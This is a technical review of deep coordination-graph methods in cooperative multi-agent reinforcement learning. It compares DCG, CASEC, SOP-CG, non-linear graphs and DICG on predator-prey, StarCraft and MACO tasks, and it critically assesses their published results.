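| Method | What it values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning, VDN, QMIX | Each agent's actions separately | Return of 0 |
| DCG, full graph | All 28 pairs, with shared parameters | Near-optimal on every seed |
| DCG, ring, line or star | 8, 7 or 7 pairs, with shared parameters | Near-optimal on some seeds, 0 on others |
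| DCG without shared parameters | All 28 pairs, each learned separately | Very slow learning |
| QTRAN | The whole joint action, then a sum of utilities fitted to it | Learns, but needs more data than DCG |
| Low-rank joint value | The whole joint action, as a sum of products over all agents | Very slow, with large differences between seeds |

In independent Q-learning, each agent learns alone and treats its teammates as part of the environment. A seed is one training run with its own random numbers. The best evidence for sharing parameters is the comparison of DCG with and without it, because both versions use the same graph. Another baseline used separate payoffs that depended on all agents' histories, and it also learned slowly.

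With the sparse graphs, each run either solved the task or earned nothing. Böhmer and colleagues suggest that in the failed runs, all the successful catches during early exploration happened between agents with no edge between them, so no payoff function recorded those rewards. Relative overgeneralisation then taught the agents to stop trying to catch, and no further successes followed. This is credible because a line connects only a quarter of the 28 pairs of agents. If early catches are spread evenly across all pairs, there is about a 32 per cent chance that the first four all happen between unconnected agents. This cannot happen with a full graph, which connects every pair. But it remains only a possible explanation, because Böhmer and colleagues did not check which pairs made the early catches.

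The star graph suggests that payoffs matter most at the start of learning. All of its edges meet at one agent, which leaves the grid after its first catch, so at most one of the four possible catches can involve two neighbours. Any star run that came close to 40 must have relied on utilities for the other catches. Utilities are enough for this once partners catch reliably.

Tao and colleagues reused the task in 2026 with penalties of 0, 2 and 5. All the methods in their main comparison, which did not include DCG, did well without a penalty. As the penalty rose, most of the existing methods learned to avoid catching and ended near 0, which confirms the original failure with newer methods. Their own method has no payoffs on edges but still did well at a penalty of 5. It chooses a joint action in several rounds, and in each round after the first it learns only how much other joint actions would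 improve on the previous choice. All worse joint actions count as 0, so the penalties around a good one disappear. Like DCG, it needs information from the whole team at test time, because it compares the rounds using a value for the full joint action.

### A signal that only one agent can see

A second task tests whether agents benefit from each other's observations. One agent can catch a prey alone, so relative overgeneralisation does not arise. At every time step, a fair coin toss decides whether a catch earns 1 or loses 1. An indicator in a random corner of the grid shows the result, but an agent can read it only from the nine squares closest to that corner.

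Agents that act only on their own observations can at best find the indicator, herd prey into its corner and catch them there. Independent Q-learning, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN were limited to such policies. With DCG, one agent can stay near the indicator while the others hunt elsewhere. The payoff between the watcher and a hunter depends on both agents' histories, so the payoff for catching can be high when the watcher sees a safe signal and low otherwise.

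The full graph nearly reached the best possible return. The ring, line and star did less well but clearly beat all the decentralised methods. In a sparse graph, only the watcher's neighbours have payoffs that depend directly on its observations. More distant agents receive max-plus messages, which contain action values rather than the observation itself.

Edges gave the hunters in the first experiment a value for their combined actions, but in this task they mainly provide information, and the watcher's own action hardly matters. DCG also has an advantage here because its decentralised competitors cannot communicate at test time. The result is good evidence that communication helps in such a task, but weaker evidence that payoffs help, because agents could share the signal in other ways.

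### StarCraft and what SMAC can test

Böhmer and colleagues also ran DCG on six StarCraft maps, five from SMAC and one that SMAC's creators supplied. The full payoff table performed poorly, so they used K = 1. They also tested DCG-S, which adds a term that depends on the true state of the game but not on the agents' actions. This term can make the value estimates more accurate during training. It never changes which joint action is best, so the agents don't need it at test time.

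DCG and VDN performed similarly on almost every map. The extra state term helped both in many cases, and DCG-S matched VDN with the same term on every map except *so_many_baneling*, which SMAC rates as easy. DCG-S clearly beat QMIX on *MMM2*, one of the hardest maps, and learned faster on *so_many_baneling*, but QMIX did better on *3s_vs_5z*, where the team has only three units.

VDN with the state term did equally well on *MMM2* without any edges, so the win there is not clear evidence for coordination graphs. *Deep Coordination Graphs* concludes that SMAC very probably does not suffer from relative overgeneralisation. According to Tao and colleagues, this is because changing one unit's action at a single step has little effect on the outcome of a battle, so the values are nearly monotonic and suit methods such as QMIX.

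SMAC is therefore a weak test of whether agents have learned to value combinations of actions. The results do show that DCG can handle a complex game, and that 28 extra payoffs need not slow learning. But a graph-based method can beat QMIX on SMAC for reasons unrelated to its graph, so it is more informative to compare the method with a version of itself without edges. In this case, that comparison showed almost no difference.

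### Beyond a sum of pairs

Sharing parameters makes pairwise payoffs easier to learn but does not enlarge the set of values that they can represent. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs*, give an example with four agents. Agent 1 first chooses between a game that always pays 7 and one whose reward depends on how many agents choose action B:

| Agents choosing B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
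|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 8 |
| Value learned by DCG | 1.32 | −0.89 | −0.77 | 1.41 | 5.89 |
| Value learned by the non-linear graph | 0.19 | −0.12 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 8.02 |

If only the number of agents choosing B matters, a sum of pairwise payoffs can be at most a quadratic function of that number, and no quadratic fits these rewards. DCG still ranked the best joint action first within the second game, but valued it at only 5.89, so agent 1 chose the safe game and the team earned 7 instead of 8.

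The non-linear graph replaces the sum with a small mixing network, which takes all the utilities and payoffs as inputs. The parity reward from the previous section shows how much this adds. Let c be the number of three agents that choose 1. Then

parity reward = max(0, 1 − c) + max(0, 1 − (c − 2)²)

The first term is 1 if no agent chooses action 1, and the second is 1 if exactly two agents choose it. Both expressions inside the brackets are sums of utilities and pairwise payoffs, because c² contains only products of two actions. Two hidden units can therefore represent a reward that no sum over pairs can match.

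Max-plus works only on sums, so it cannot search this network directly. Kang and colleagues use hidden units that each follow one of two straight lines, depending on whether their input is positive. Once the line for every unit is fixed, the network is a weighted sum and max-plus can search it. With w hidden units, there are 2ʷ ways to fix the lines. The algorithm can solve each case and keep the best answer, which is the true optimum if max-plus makes no errors.

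This works because all weights after the first layer are non-negative, so for any joint action, the correct choice of lines gives a value at least as high as any other choice. If a solution is found with the wrong lines, its true value is therefore at least as high as the value computed with those lines.

The number of searches grows from eight with three hidden units to 1,024 with ten. A faster version starts with every unit on its upper line, finds the best joint action, checks which lines that action uses, and repeats. It may stop at a local optimum, though in tests it cut the running time by 50 to 65 per cent and chose actions of nearly the same value. With five seeds per task, the non-linear graph did significantly better than DCG on MACO, a collection of coordination tasks, and generally better on a pursuit task. However, the team needs the true state whenever it acts, even at test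 time, because the state sets the mixing network's weights, which affect which joint action is best.

Böhmer and colleagues note that DCG could also go beyond pairs by using payoffs for three or more agents, again built from products, but that this would need more data. Their low-rank joint value, which amounts to a single payoff for all eight agents, learned very slowly.

Not all hypergraph methods have such payoffs. *HYGMA* (Liu and Li, 2025) sorts agents into groups with similar state histories and connects each group by a hyper-edge. Members share their observations through a neural network on this hypergraph, and each agent's value takes the result as an extra input. The hyper-edges carry this information but no group payoff. In the value-based version, a mixing network like QMIX's then combines the individual values, so the joint value is still monotonic in them.

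Liu and Li report faster learning or higher win rates than their baselines on three SMAC maps, with about 36 per cent more training time. On one map, replacing the hypergraph network with an ordinary graph network worsened the results, as did putting all agents in one group. Grouping seems useful for deciding what information to share. SMAC depends little on joint action values, so these results do not show whether group payoffs would help.

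### Pairwise payoffs with constraints

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues apply shared pairwise payoffs to teams that must earn a reward while limiting a cost, such as collisions. Their network gives two values for every pair of actions, one for future reward and one for future cost, with costs counted as negative. When the team acts, it adds the two:

Q = Q_reward + λ Q_cost

and runs message passing on the result. For example, one action might have a reward value of 10 and a cost value of −5, and another 9 and −1. With λ = 0 the first is better, but with λ = 0.5 the totals are 7.5 and 8.5, so the second wins. The user can thus make a trained team more or less cautious without retraining it.

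The theory behind this method assumes independent transitions (each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action) and rewards that are sums over pairs of agents. For a fixed policy in which each agent acts on its own state, the expected return then splits into pairwise parts. The optimal value need not split this way, as the earlier example of three agents preparing for a project shows. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues prove that the split is exact if no agent belongs to more than one pair. Otherwise, they add an error term of β/(1 − γ), or 100β when γ = 0.99. Here β measures how much is lost by choosing the best actions for each pair separately.

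The assumption of independent transitions excludes many tasks, including DCG's own predator–prey game, where agents block each other's way and a joint catch removes both agents involved. The experiments use a navigation task in which agents must spread out over a set of landmarks and can pass through each other, which satisfies this first assumption. The second holds only loosely because the team's reward depends on the nearest agent to each landmark. According to the appendix, the rewards given to pairs do not sum to the team reward when there are three or more agents.

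The same experiments provide a new test of DCG, though with only two seeds. With three agents, DCG covered 22 to 24 per cent of the landmarks, compared with 16 to 21 per cent for independent Q-learning and 6 to 8 per cent for QMIX. With ten agents, DCG covered 19 to 22 per cent, independent Q-learning 15 to 17 per cent and QMIX below 1 per cent. DCG also had several times as many collisions as QMIX at every team size.

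With three agents, the constrained method covered up to 48 per cent of landmarks and had far fewer collisions than DCG. It also received a separate reward for each pair, based on how much each agent contributed, so the graph alone may not explain the gap. The paper's main text reports coverage of 70 to 82 per cent, which its results table does not support. The table also does not fully support the claim that the method beats every baseline at all team sizes. With ten agents, MAPPO, a method that trains the agents' policies directly, covered 17.4 per cent of landmarks with 0.039 collisions per step. The closest settings of the constrained method covered 12.2 per cent with 0.034 collisions and 21.8 per cent with 0.053, so neither setting beat MAPPO on both measures.

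## Sparse graphs chosen at each step: CASEC and SOP-CG

Sharing one network among all pairs makes payoffs easier to learn, but the agents still have to find the joint action with the highest total payoff, which is hard on a dense graph. Suppose each agent has two actions, and certain pairs earn 1 if they choose differently. Finding the best joint action then means dividing the agents into two groups that separate as many of those pairs as possible. This is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe no algorithm can solve every case quickly.

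Accepting an approximate answer does not remove the difficulty. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs*, show this by translating a problem about constraints into a coordination graph. Each variable becomes an agent, each of its possible values becomes an action, and each constraint on two variables becomes a payoff of 1 for the combinations that satisfy it. Known results on such problems then imply that, on a complete graph with A actions per agent, it is NP-hard to guarantee even a fraction of the best value of order

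log A / √A

This fraction shrinks towards zero as A grows, so no fast algorithm can guarantee a fixed percentage for every number of actions. On a graph without cycles, however, message passing finds the exact answer in polynomial time.

These results concern the worst case, and the best joint action may be easier to find with real payoffs. Yang and colleagues therefore measured how often max-plus (which they call max-sum) finds it. They generated complete graphs of 2 to 18 agents with three actions each, using 1,000 random seeds, and drew every payoff from −1, 0 and 1 plus some noise. They found the right answer by brute force, checking 3¹⁸ = 387,420,489 joint actions for 18 agents. They ran max-plus for 100 rounds, although most earlier methods use fewer than ten. Its accuracy still dropped steadily as the number of agents grew, and its choices fell further short of the best value.

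The test used random payoffs rather than learned ones, and it took the joint action given by the final messages, whereas DCG keeps the best one found in any round of message passing. A second experiment with trained networks is more convincing. It divides 3k agents into k groups of three. Each agent that chooses action B reduces the team's reward by 0.5, and the team gains 2.5 if all three members of a group choose it. In each round of the game, only one group has B available to all its members, so the best possible return is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. DCG with a complete graph earned little once there were five or more groups, and its searches found the best joint action far less often as the team grew.

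### CASEC: keeping the payoffs that vary most

If dense graphs are hard to search, one remedy is to remove edges before searching. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Sparse Coordination Graphs*, do this with a method called CASEC. It scores the edge between agents i and j by how much the payoff depends on j's action:

ζᵢⱼ = max over aᵢ of Var over aⱼ of [ fᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) ]

The algorithm scores the edge between agents i and j by computing the variance of the payoff over agent j's actions for each action of agent i, then taking the largest of these variances. It keeps a fixed share of the edges, those with the highest scores. Payoffs depend on what the two agents have observed, so the graph can change at every step.

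Here are three pairs of agents, each choosing between catching and waiting:

| Pair | Payoff if i catches (j catches / j waits) | Payoff if i waits (j catches / j waits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hunters beside a dangerous animal | 10 / −5 | −5 / 0 | 56.25 |
| Two agents with a small bonus for acting together | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.25 |
| Agent j beside an easy prey, agent i far away | 8 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 16 |

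When the first hunter catches, the payoff is 10 or −5, each 7.5 from the average, so the variance is 7.5² = 56.25. When it waits, the variance is only 6.25. CASEC would correctly keep this edge first.

The other two rows show a weakness. The third pair has nothing to coordinate, because agent j should catch no matter what agent i does, yet its edge scores much higher than the second pair's. Wang and colleagues also tried subtracting both agents' utilities from the payoff before taking the variance. With this change, the third score drops to 0 if agent j's utility for catching is also 8. The variant gave similar final results in their experiments, but they recommend the plain score because learning was faster and steadier with it.

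Training adds a small penalty on the average variance of all payoffs. This keeps a payoff table nearly flat unless the rewards require it to vary, so the important edges are easier to pick out.

To justify the score, Wang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability that agents i and j keep the same actions after the edge between them is removed. With everything else fixed, a lower score gives a higher bound. The bound also depends on how much the message along the edge varies and how far other payoffs fall short of the best one. But the printed formula cannot be right in general, because it changes with the units of reward. Multiplying every payoff in the hunters' game by 0.001 does not change the best joint action, but raises the bound on this probability from below 0 to far above 1. The support for the score therefore comes from intuition and experiments.

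CASEC uses the sparse graph only to choose actions, both when the team acts and when the algorithm computes training targets. The joint value is still the sum of the payoffs of all pairs of agents. CASEC can therefore represent as much as DCG, but the joint action it picks may not maximize its own value function.

### Unstable graphs and action representations

Choosing edges by their estimated payoffs creates a feedback loop. An error in the estimates can put the wrong edges in the graph, which leads to worse actions and targets, and these distort the estimates further. Large payoff tables, such as those with 256 entries on the StarCraft map *MMM2*, make this worse because most entries rarely get new data.

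Wang and colleagues slow the loop down by scoring edges with an older copy of the payoff network, which training replaces only from time to time. They also replace the separate entries with action representations. A small network first learns a short vector z(a) for each action by predicting the next observation and reward. After 50,000 steps these vectors stay fixed, and the payoff becomes

fᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) = h(τᵢ, τⱼ) · [z(aᵢ), z(aⱼ)]

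where τᵢ and τⱼ are the agents' histories, h is a vector that the payoff network computes from them, and the square brackets join two vectors end to end. Every update to h now affects the payoffs of all action pairs.

As printed, the product in this formula splits into one term that depends on aᵢ and another that depends on aⱼ. For given histories, the payoff is therefore a sum of two single-agent terms, and no choice of h can represent the hunters' game. The edge still lets one agent's preferences depend on what the other has observed, so it is more a communication link than a value for combined actions. This limitation affects only the StarCraft experiments, since CASEC uses ordinary payoff tables elsewhere.

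In those experiments, CASEC clearly beat DCG with low-rank payoffs on *5m_vs_6m* and *MMM2*. But a complete graph with the same action representations did about as well as CASEC after five million steps, though it learned more slowly. Without these representations, CASEC's training diverged on *5m_vs_6m*. Better payoff estimates seem to explain most of the final improvement over DCG, and the sparse graph seems to explain some of the faster learning.

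### SOP-CG: allowing only graphs that are easy to search

Max-plus can still fail on CASEC's graphs, because a graph with few edges may contain cycles. Yang and colleagues instead restrict the team to a class of graphs without any. Their method, SOP-CG, treats the choice of graph as one more action, as if an extra agent made it:

Q(τ, a; G) = Σᵢ fᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ ∈ G fᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

(a*, G*) = the joint action and graph that maximise Q(τ, a; G)

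The training target likewise uses the highest value over all joint actions and all allowed graphs at the next step. The agents can work out the graph together by communicating, so no extra agent is needed.

In the first class of graphs, each agent coordinates with exactly one other, with one left over if the number of agents is odd. The best total for a pair does not depend on anyone else's action, so the algorithm can compute it for every possible pair and then use a standard matching algorithm to find the best pairing of all the agents, in time proportional to n³.

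The other class consists of trees, which connect all n agents with n − 1 edges. SOP-CG can find the best joint action on a given tree exactly and quickly, but finding the best tree is harder, so it builds one greedily. It starts with no edges and repeatedly adds the edge that most increases the best total value without creating a cycle.

Both classes give up much of the capacity of a complete graph. A complete graph has n(n − 1)/2 edges and a tree has n − 1, which is a fraction 2/n of them. With 15 agents, a complete graph has 105 edges, a tree has 14, and a pairing has seven. Yang and colleagues assume that each step needs few edges even when the whole task needs many, so a graph that changes with the situation can make up for much of the loss.

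For example, in the game with groups of three, a tree over seven groups can include at most 14 edges inside groups, two in each, and SOP-CG learned to choose all 14. Two edges cannot represent the reward for three agents exactly, but they can make the right decision score highest. If B has a utility of −3 for each agent, and each of the two edges adds 5 when both its agents choose B, the total is 1 if all three choose B, 0 if nobody does, and negative otherwise. SOP-CG earned the best possible return with up to 21 agents.

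Taking a maximum over graphs also worsens Q-learning's tendency to overestimate values, which arises because the highest estimate is often one that is too high by chance. SOP-CG corrects for this during training. When comparing an executed joint action with its target, it uses the graph that currently gives that action its highest value, not the graph the team used at the time. Lowering the highest value limits the values under all other graphs too. Without this correction, SOP-CG often got stuck with poor strategies on a pursuit task and sometimes collapsed.

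This correction also means that training fits the maximum of several sums, which can represent rewards that a single sum cannot. Suppose three agents receive a reward of 1 if at least two of them choose action 1, and 0 otherwise. The alternating sum used earlier for the parity reward is 3 − 1 = 2 here, not 0, so no sum of pairwise payoffs equals this reward, even on a complete graph. SOP-CG can represent it by choosing one edge at a time, with a payoff of 1 if both connected agents choose action 1 and 0 otherwise. The maximum over the three possible edges is then 1 exactly when at least two agents choose action 1.

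### Results on the MACO benchmark

To test CASEC, Wang and colleagues assembled the Multi-Agent Coordination benchmark (MACO), which extends older coordination problems:

| Task | Agents | What the team earns or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Aloha | 10 | 0.1 for each radio message an island sends, −10 if neighbouring islands' messages collide |
| Pursuit | 10 | 1 if two predators catch a prey together, −1 if one tries alone |
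| Hallway | 12 | 1 for each group whose members reach the goal at the same moment; a penalty if several groups try at once |
| Sensor | 15 | −1 per scan; 3 if two sensors scan the same target, plus 1.5 for each further sensor |
| Gather | 5 | 10 if all meet at the right goal, 5 if all meet at another, −5 if only some reach the right one |
| Disperse | 12 | −1 for each agent missing from the hospital that needs staff |

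In Gather, only agents that start near the correct goal know which goal is correct. In Disperse, the hospital that needs agents and the number it needs change at every step.

CASEC did much better than VDN and QMIX, which struggle with relative overgeneralisation and cannot share observations. It also sent at least half as few max-plus messages as a complete graph would on five of the six tasks. Wang and colleagues then compared different ways of choosing edges, using the same variance penalty in training. These are the scores after convergence, averaged over eight seeds:

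| Task | Messages saved by CASEC | All edges | Random edges | Highest-variance edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha | 80% | 49.9 | 37.1 | 49.4 |
| Pursuit | 70% | 4.76 | 4.72 | 4.83 |
| Hallway | 50% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Sensor | 90% | 0.0 | 15.0 | 25.8 |
| Gather | 30% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disperse | 60% | 8.02 | 7.71 | 8.57 |

The paper concludes that most adaptive sparse graphs perform much better than complete ones. The final scores support this strongly for Sensor and weakly for Disperse, but show almost no difference on the other four tasks. Agents do seem to learn somewhat faster with sparse graphs. Averaged over all of training, graphs that kept only the highest-variance edges scored 41.9 on Aloha, against 36.8 for complete graphs, and 7.77 against 6.67 on Disperse.

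Randomly chosen edges outperformed a complete graph only in Sensor, so having fewer edges does not reliably improve performance by itself. A graph that chose edges by attention to the agents' observations had the best score on Disperse, 9.45, but scored 0.01 on Hallway.

SOP-CG beat DCG and CASEC on three of the six tasks. It earned more than twice the return of the best competitor on Sensor and came close to the optimum on a harder version of Pursuit with 20 predators. Pairings did better than trees on Pursuit, where two agents are enough to catch the prey, but trees did much better on Tag, a task outside MACO in which ten slow agents have to surround three faster opponents.

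Yang and colleagues also ran DCG on two fixed trees, a line and a star, to see whether the graph had to change. The line did well on Sensor, where it connects many neighbouring sensors, and the star did well on Disperse. Each did poorly on other tasks, while SOP-CG did well on every task. A fixed sparse graph can therefore work if it suits the task.

### Removing cycles without isolating agents

CASEC scores each edge by itself, so it can cut an agent off from the rest of the team while leaving many cycles elsewhere. Järnefelt, Kallel and D’Eramo (2024), in *Cyclicity-Regularized Coordination Graphs*, correct the score for the shape of the graph:

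ξᵢⱼ = ζᵢⱼ / (1 − Ωᵢⱼ)

Here Ωᵢⱼ is what the electrical resistance between agents i and j would be if every edge were a one-ohm resistor. If the edge joining them is the only route between them, Ωᵢⱼ is 1 and the corrected score is infinite. Other routes lower both Ωᵢⱼ and the corrected score.

For example, suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, and agent 4 is connected only to agent 3. Each edge in the triangle has a variance score of 5, and the edge to agent 4 has a score of 1. CASEC would remove the edge to agent 4 and isolate that agent. With the correction, each triangle edge is a one-ohm route parallel to a two-ohm route, so the resistance between its ends is 2/3 and its corrected score is 5 ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 15. The edge to agent 4 has no parallel route, so its resistance is 1 and its corrected score is infinite. The algorithm therefore removes one side of the triangle, which leaves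 a tree.

Recomputing the resistances after each edge is removed keeps the graph connected until only a tree remains. To save time, the practical version removes edges in batches and always keeps one tree of high-variance edges.

Järnefelt and colleagues tested the search on 1,000 random graphs of 11 agents. Once they removed 82 per cent of the edges, their graphs were trees and max-plus always found the best joint action. On graphs with equally many edges chosen by variance alone, max-plus still gave the wrong answer in more than 5 per cent of cases. Because the best action is defined on the reduced graph, the test does not measure any value lost by removing edges.

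On MACO, the corrected score generally did better than CASEC at the same or a similar number of edges. On Gather, it did about as well with 40 per cent of the edges as CASEC with 70 per cent. In one failed Gather episode, CASEC had disconnected an agent that lacked information about where the others were heading, and that agent went to the wrong goal. Applying the corrected score to the same trained network reconnected the agent, and the whole team reached the right goal.

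For a team of five, keeping 40 per cent of the edges leaves four, the number in a tree. CASEC also reduced the graph to a tree on Aloha and Sensor, so on half of MACO's tasks it worked much like SOP-CG's tree version. The paper does not compare the two methods.

### Do fewer edges generalise better?

A sparse graph could improve results because the agents find better joint actions, have fewer payoffs to estimate accurately, or need fewer messages. Only the second would be a gain in generalisation. Neither the CASEC nor the SOP-CG experiments measure how well the networks predict the value of untried joint actions, so the evidence for better generalisation is indirect.

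A small test on Aloha best isolates the effect of the action search. Yang and colleagues gave DCG a fixed graph of the islands that interfere with each other, and it reached about the same peak as SOP-CG. When they replaced max-plus with a search through every joint action, DCG did better than SOP-CG. The graph was the same in both runs, so better maximisation must have caused the improvement. The result is also evidence against making graphs sparse for its own sake. Exact search on the islands' graph, which has 13 edges because ten islands in two rows of five form 13 neighbouring pairs, beat exact search on a tree, which can have only nine.

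DCG's poor result on Sensor is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues attribute it to inaccurate searches among 15 agents. But when Wang and colleagues removed edges from a trained DCG model, its performance did not change, so its payoffs had no useful effect on its actions. Inaccurate searches during training could still be the original cause, because they distort the learning targets. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that one shared network could not learn accurate payoffs for so many pairs, most of which have no reason to coordinate.

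The same experiment gave the opposite result for CASEC: once trained, it performed better with more edges. During training, an intermediate number worked best. On Sensor, sparsity during training therefore seems to help CASEC learn useful payoffs, and adding edges afterwards seems to do no harm. This is the best evidence that sparsity improves payoff estimation, but it comes from one task, and the number of edges also affects the searches used in training.

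All pairs share one payoff network in these methods, so removing edges does not reduce the number of parameters. How that network represents payoffs can matter as much as the graph. Järnefelt and colleagues found that writing each payoff as the two agents' utilities plus a learned correction strongly affected results on Sensor, and they used this form for every graph method they compared.

Later comparisons do not show a general advantage for sparse graphs. Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Meta Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, reran four MACO tasks with four seeds each:

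| Method | Gather (wins) | Disperse (return) | Pursuit (prey caught) | Hallway (wins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCG, all edges | 78% | −2.0 | 4.4 | 98% |
| CASEC | 67% | −1.8 | 3.5 | 5% |

They set CASEC's threshold to 0.3 on every task, which keeps 30 per cent of the edges, whereas Wang and colleagues had kept 50 per cent on Hallway and 70 per cent on Gather. This difference may explain CASEC's poor results on those two tasks, but not on Pursuit, where Wang and colleagues had also kept 30 per cent.

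On the StarCraft map *MMM2*, *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that DCG did worse with a fixed, hand-made sparse graph than with all edges. The paper suggests this is because max-plus becomes less accurate with fewer edges. But in the tests on random graphs, removing edges made max-plus more accurate, so it seems more likely that the sparse graph lacked an edge the team needed.

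How the sparse methods compare depends on the task. *Inferring Latent Temporal Sparse Coordination Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Lu and Xuan, 2024) found SOP-CG better than CASEC on three StarCraft maps and worse on two. It reports a weight of 0.3 for CASEC's variance penalty, 3,000 times the original value, so the comparison may be unfair to CASEC. *Influence Enhanced Sparse Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaced simple rules for choosing edges with a network that learns how much agents influence one another, and reports faster learning and more wins on StarCraft and MACO. Complete graphs are still used for smaller teams. In 2026, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues kept all 45 pairs for their ten agents and damped the max-plus messages by mixing each new message with the previous one.

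CASEC's figures for communication savings cover only max-plus messages, so the overall savings are smaller. To score an edge, CASEC needs that pair's payoffs, so the two agents must first share their summaries, as in DCG. In Hallway, 12 agents that send each other summaries of 64 numbers transmit 12 × 11 × 64 = 8,448 numbers. Five rounds of max-plus on the complete graph add 1,980 more. Halving the number of edges removes 990 of these, or about 9 per cent of the total. If each agent can broadcast its summary to everyone, the saving is about 36 per cent. SOP-CG also needs payoffs for all pairs to choose its graph, and Yang and colleagues state that reducing communication was not their main aim.

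Computing time changes little for the same reason. Wang and colleagues found that CASEC chose actions 3 to 9 per cent faster than DCG when it kept a fifth of the edges. But on Hallway, Järnefelt and colleagues found that CASEC took 2.5 seconds to make 1,000 choices, compared with 2.2 seconds for DCG and 2.9 to 3.4 seconds for their own method.

One way to avoid messages at test time is to use the graph only in training. Siu, Traish and Xu (2021) do this in *Dynamic Coordination Graph for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The network that mixes the agents' utilities uses a new graph for each state, and after training each agent acts on its own utility alone. This also removes the search, but the agents can no longer adjust their choices to one another when they act.

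For large teams, the main obstacle becomes the time and memory needed to compute the payoffs. On a StarCraft map with 27 agents, which form 351 pairs, Duan and colleagues could not complete two million training steps with SOP-CG or DCG within a week, and CASEC ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte graphics card. Their own method finished. It also learns a sparse graph, but uses it only to pass information between agents and computes no payoffs for pairs of actions.

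## Deep implicit coordination graphs: attention in place of explicit payoffs

If payoffs for every pair of agents take too long to compute and search, a method can leave them out. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) presents DICG, which uses a graph only to decide how much of each agent's information reaches the others. Each agent then chooses its own action. Every pair of agents has a weight instead of an edge that is either present or absent. Small changes to the weights cause small changes in the output, so ordinary neural-network training can learn the graph along with the rest of the model.

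### From observations to a weighted graph

DICG first passes each agent's observation through a shared network, which produces a vector eᵢ called an embedding. It then uses a learned matrix Wₐ to score every pair of agents, and turns agent i's scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

sᵢⱼ = eᵢᵀ Wₐ eⱼ

Mᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

This is a form of attention, the mechanism language models use to relate the words of a text. The printed formula for the score has eᵢ in both places, which must be a misprint because the formula as printed would give every teammate the same weight.

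The weights form a soft adjacency matrix M. An ordinary adjacency matrix has a 1 for each edge and a 0 everywhere else, while M can have any value in between. DICG uses it in a graph convolution:

H⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ(M H⁽ˡ⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾), starting from H⁽⁰⁾ = E

Row i of E is agent i's embedding. Multiplying by M replaces each row with a weighted average over the whole team, W⁽ˡ⁾ is another learned matrix, and σ is a non-linear function. DICG applies two such layers with the same M, then adds the original embeddings:

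Ẽ = E + H⁽²⁾

This last step, a residual connection, helps gradients reach the earlier layers and keeps the averaging from obscuring an agent's own observations.

For example, let the embeddings of three agents be single numbers that measure how close each one is to a prey: 1, 2 and 0. With all learned matrices equal to 1, one layer and no σ, the calculation is as follows:

| Agent | Own embedding | Weight on agent 1 | Weight on agent 2 | Weight on agent 3 | Weighted average | Final embedding |
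|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 1.58 | 2.58 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 3.85 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Agent 3 sees no prey, but its final embedding shows that its teammates do. Unlike the edges of a coordination graph, the weights have a direction. Agent 1 gives agent 2 a weight of 0.67, while agent 2 gives agent 1 only 0.12. No weight is ever exactly zero, so every agent needs some information from every other agent.

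### What is lost without payoffs

The weights in M depend on the agents' observations, not their actions. DICG therefore has no term for the value of two actions taken together, and it never searches for the best joint action. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their "implicit coordination graph" is not a coordination graph in the usual sense. It also does not factorise the joint action value, because it does not estimate that value. Gupta and colleagues later applied attention to the agents' individual actions in Action-Graph Policies.

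DICG uses actor–critic training. The actor is the policy, which gives a probability for each of an agent's actions. The critic estimates the future reward from the current situation, and training makes an action more likely if the outcome was better than the critic's estimate. Each agent samples its action separately, so the joint policy is a product:

π(a₁, …, aₙ) = π₁(a₁ | ẽ₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | ẽₙ)

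Such a policy can always choose a single best joint action if the agents have shared enough information, but it cannot mix two joint actions. For example, two hunters who sample their actions independently cannot both go left half the time and both go right the other half without sometimes splitting up.

Relative overgeneralisation can therefore still occur. In the two-hunter game, if the partner acts at random and the penalty is high enough, catching scores worse on average than waiting. Neither sharing observations nor improving the critic changes this. The critic's estimate does not depend on the hunter's action, so it reduces noise in the updates without changing their average direction.

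### In the policy or only in the critic

The first version of DICG feeds the mixed embeddings to the policies, so the agents must communicate whenever they act. With embeddings of 64 numbers, this takes as much communication as DCG needs on a full graph before it can compute payoffs. All agents have the same networks, so each can then do the remaining calculations itself, without max-plus messages.

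In the second version, only the critic uses the graph. Each policy takes only its own agent's observations as input, and the critic is needed only during training, so this is centralised training with decentralised execution. Iqbal and Sha (2018), in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had already put attention in a central critic for decentralised policies, and DICG adds the graph convolution.

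Li and colleagues compared both versions with two baselines trained by the same algorithm. Each policy sees only its own agent's observation in the first baseline and the concatenated observations of all agents in the second.

The first experiment used a predator–prey task much like DCG's, with an added penalty of 0.1 per step. Only DICG reliably learned near-optimal behaviour as the penalty for lone capture attempts rose. The decentralised baseline learned more slowly and ended with a lower return, and the centralised baseline earned a positive return only when lone attempts were not penalised.

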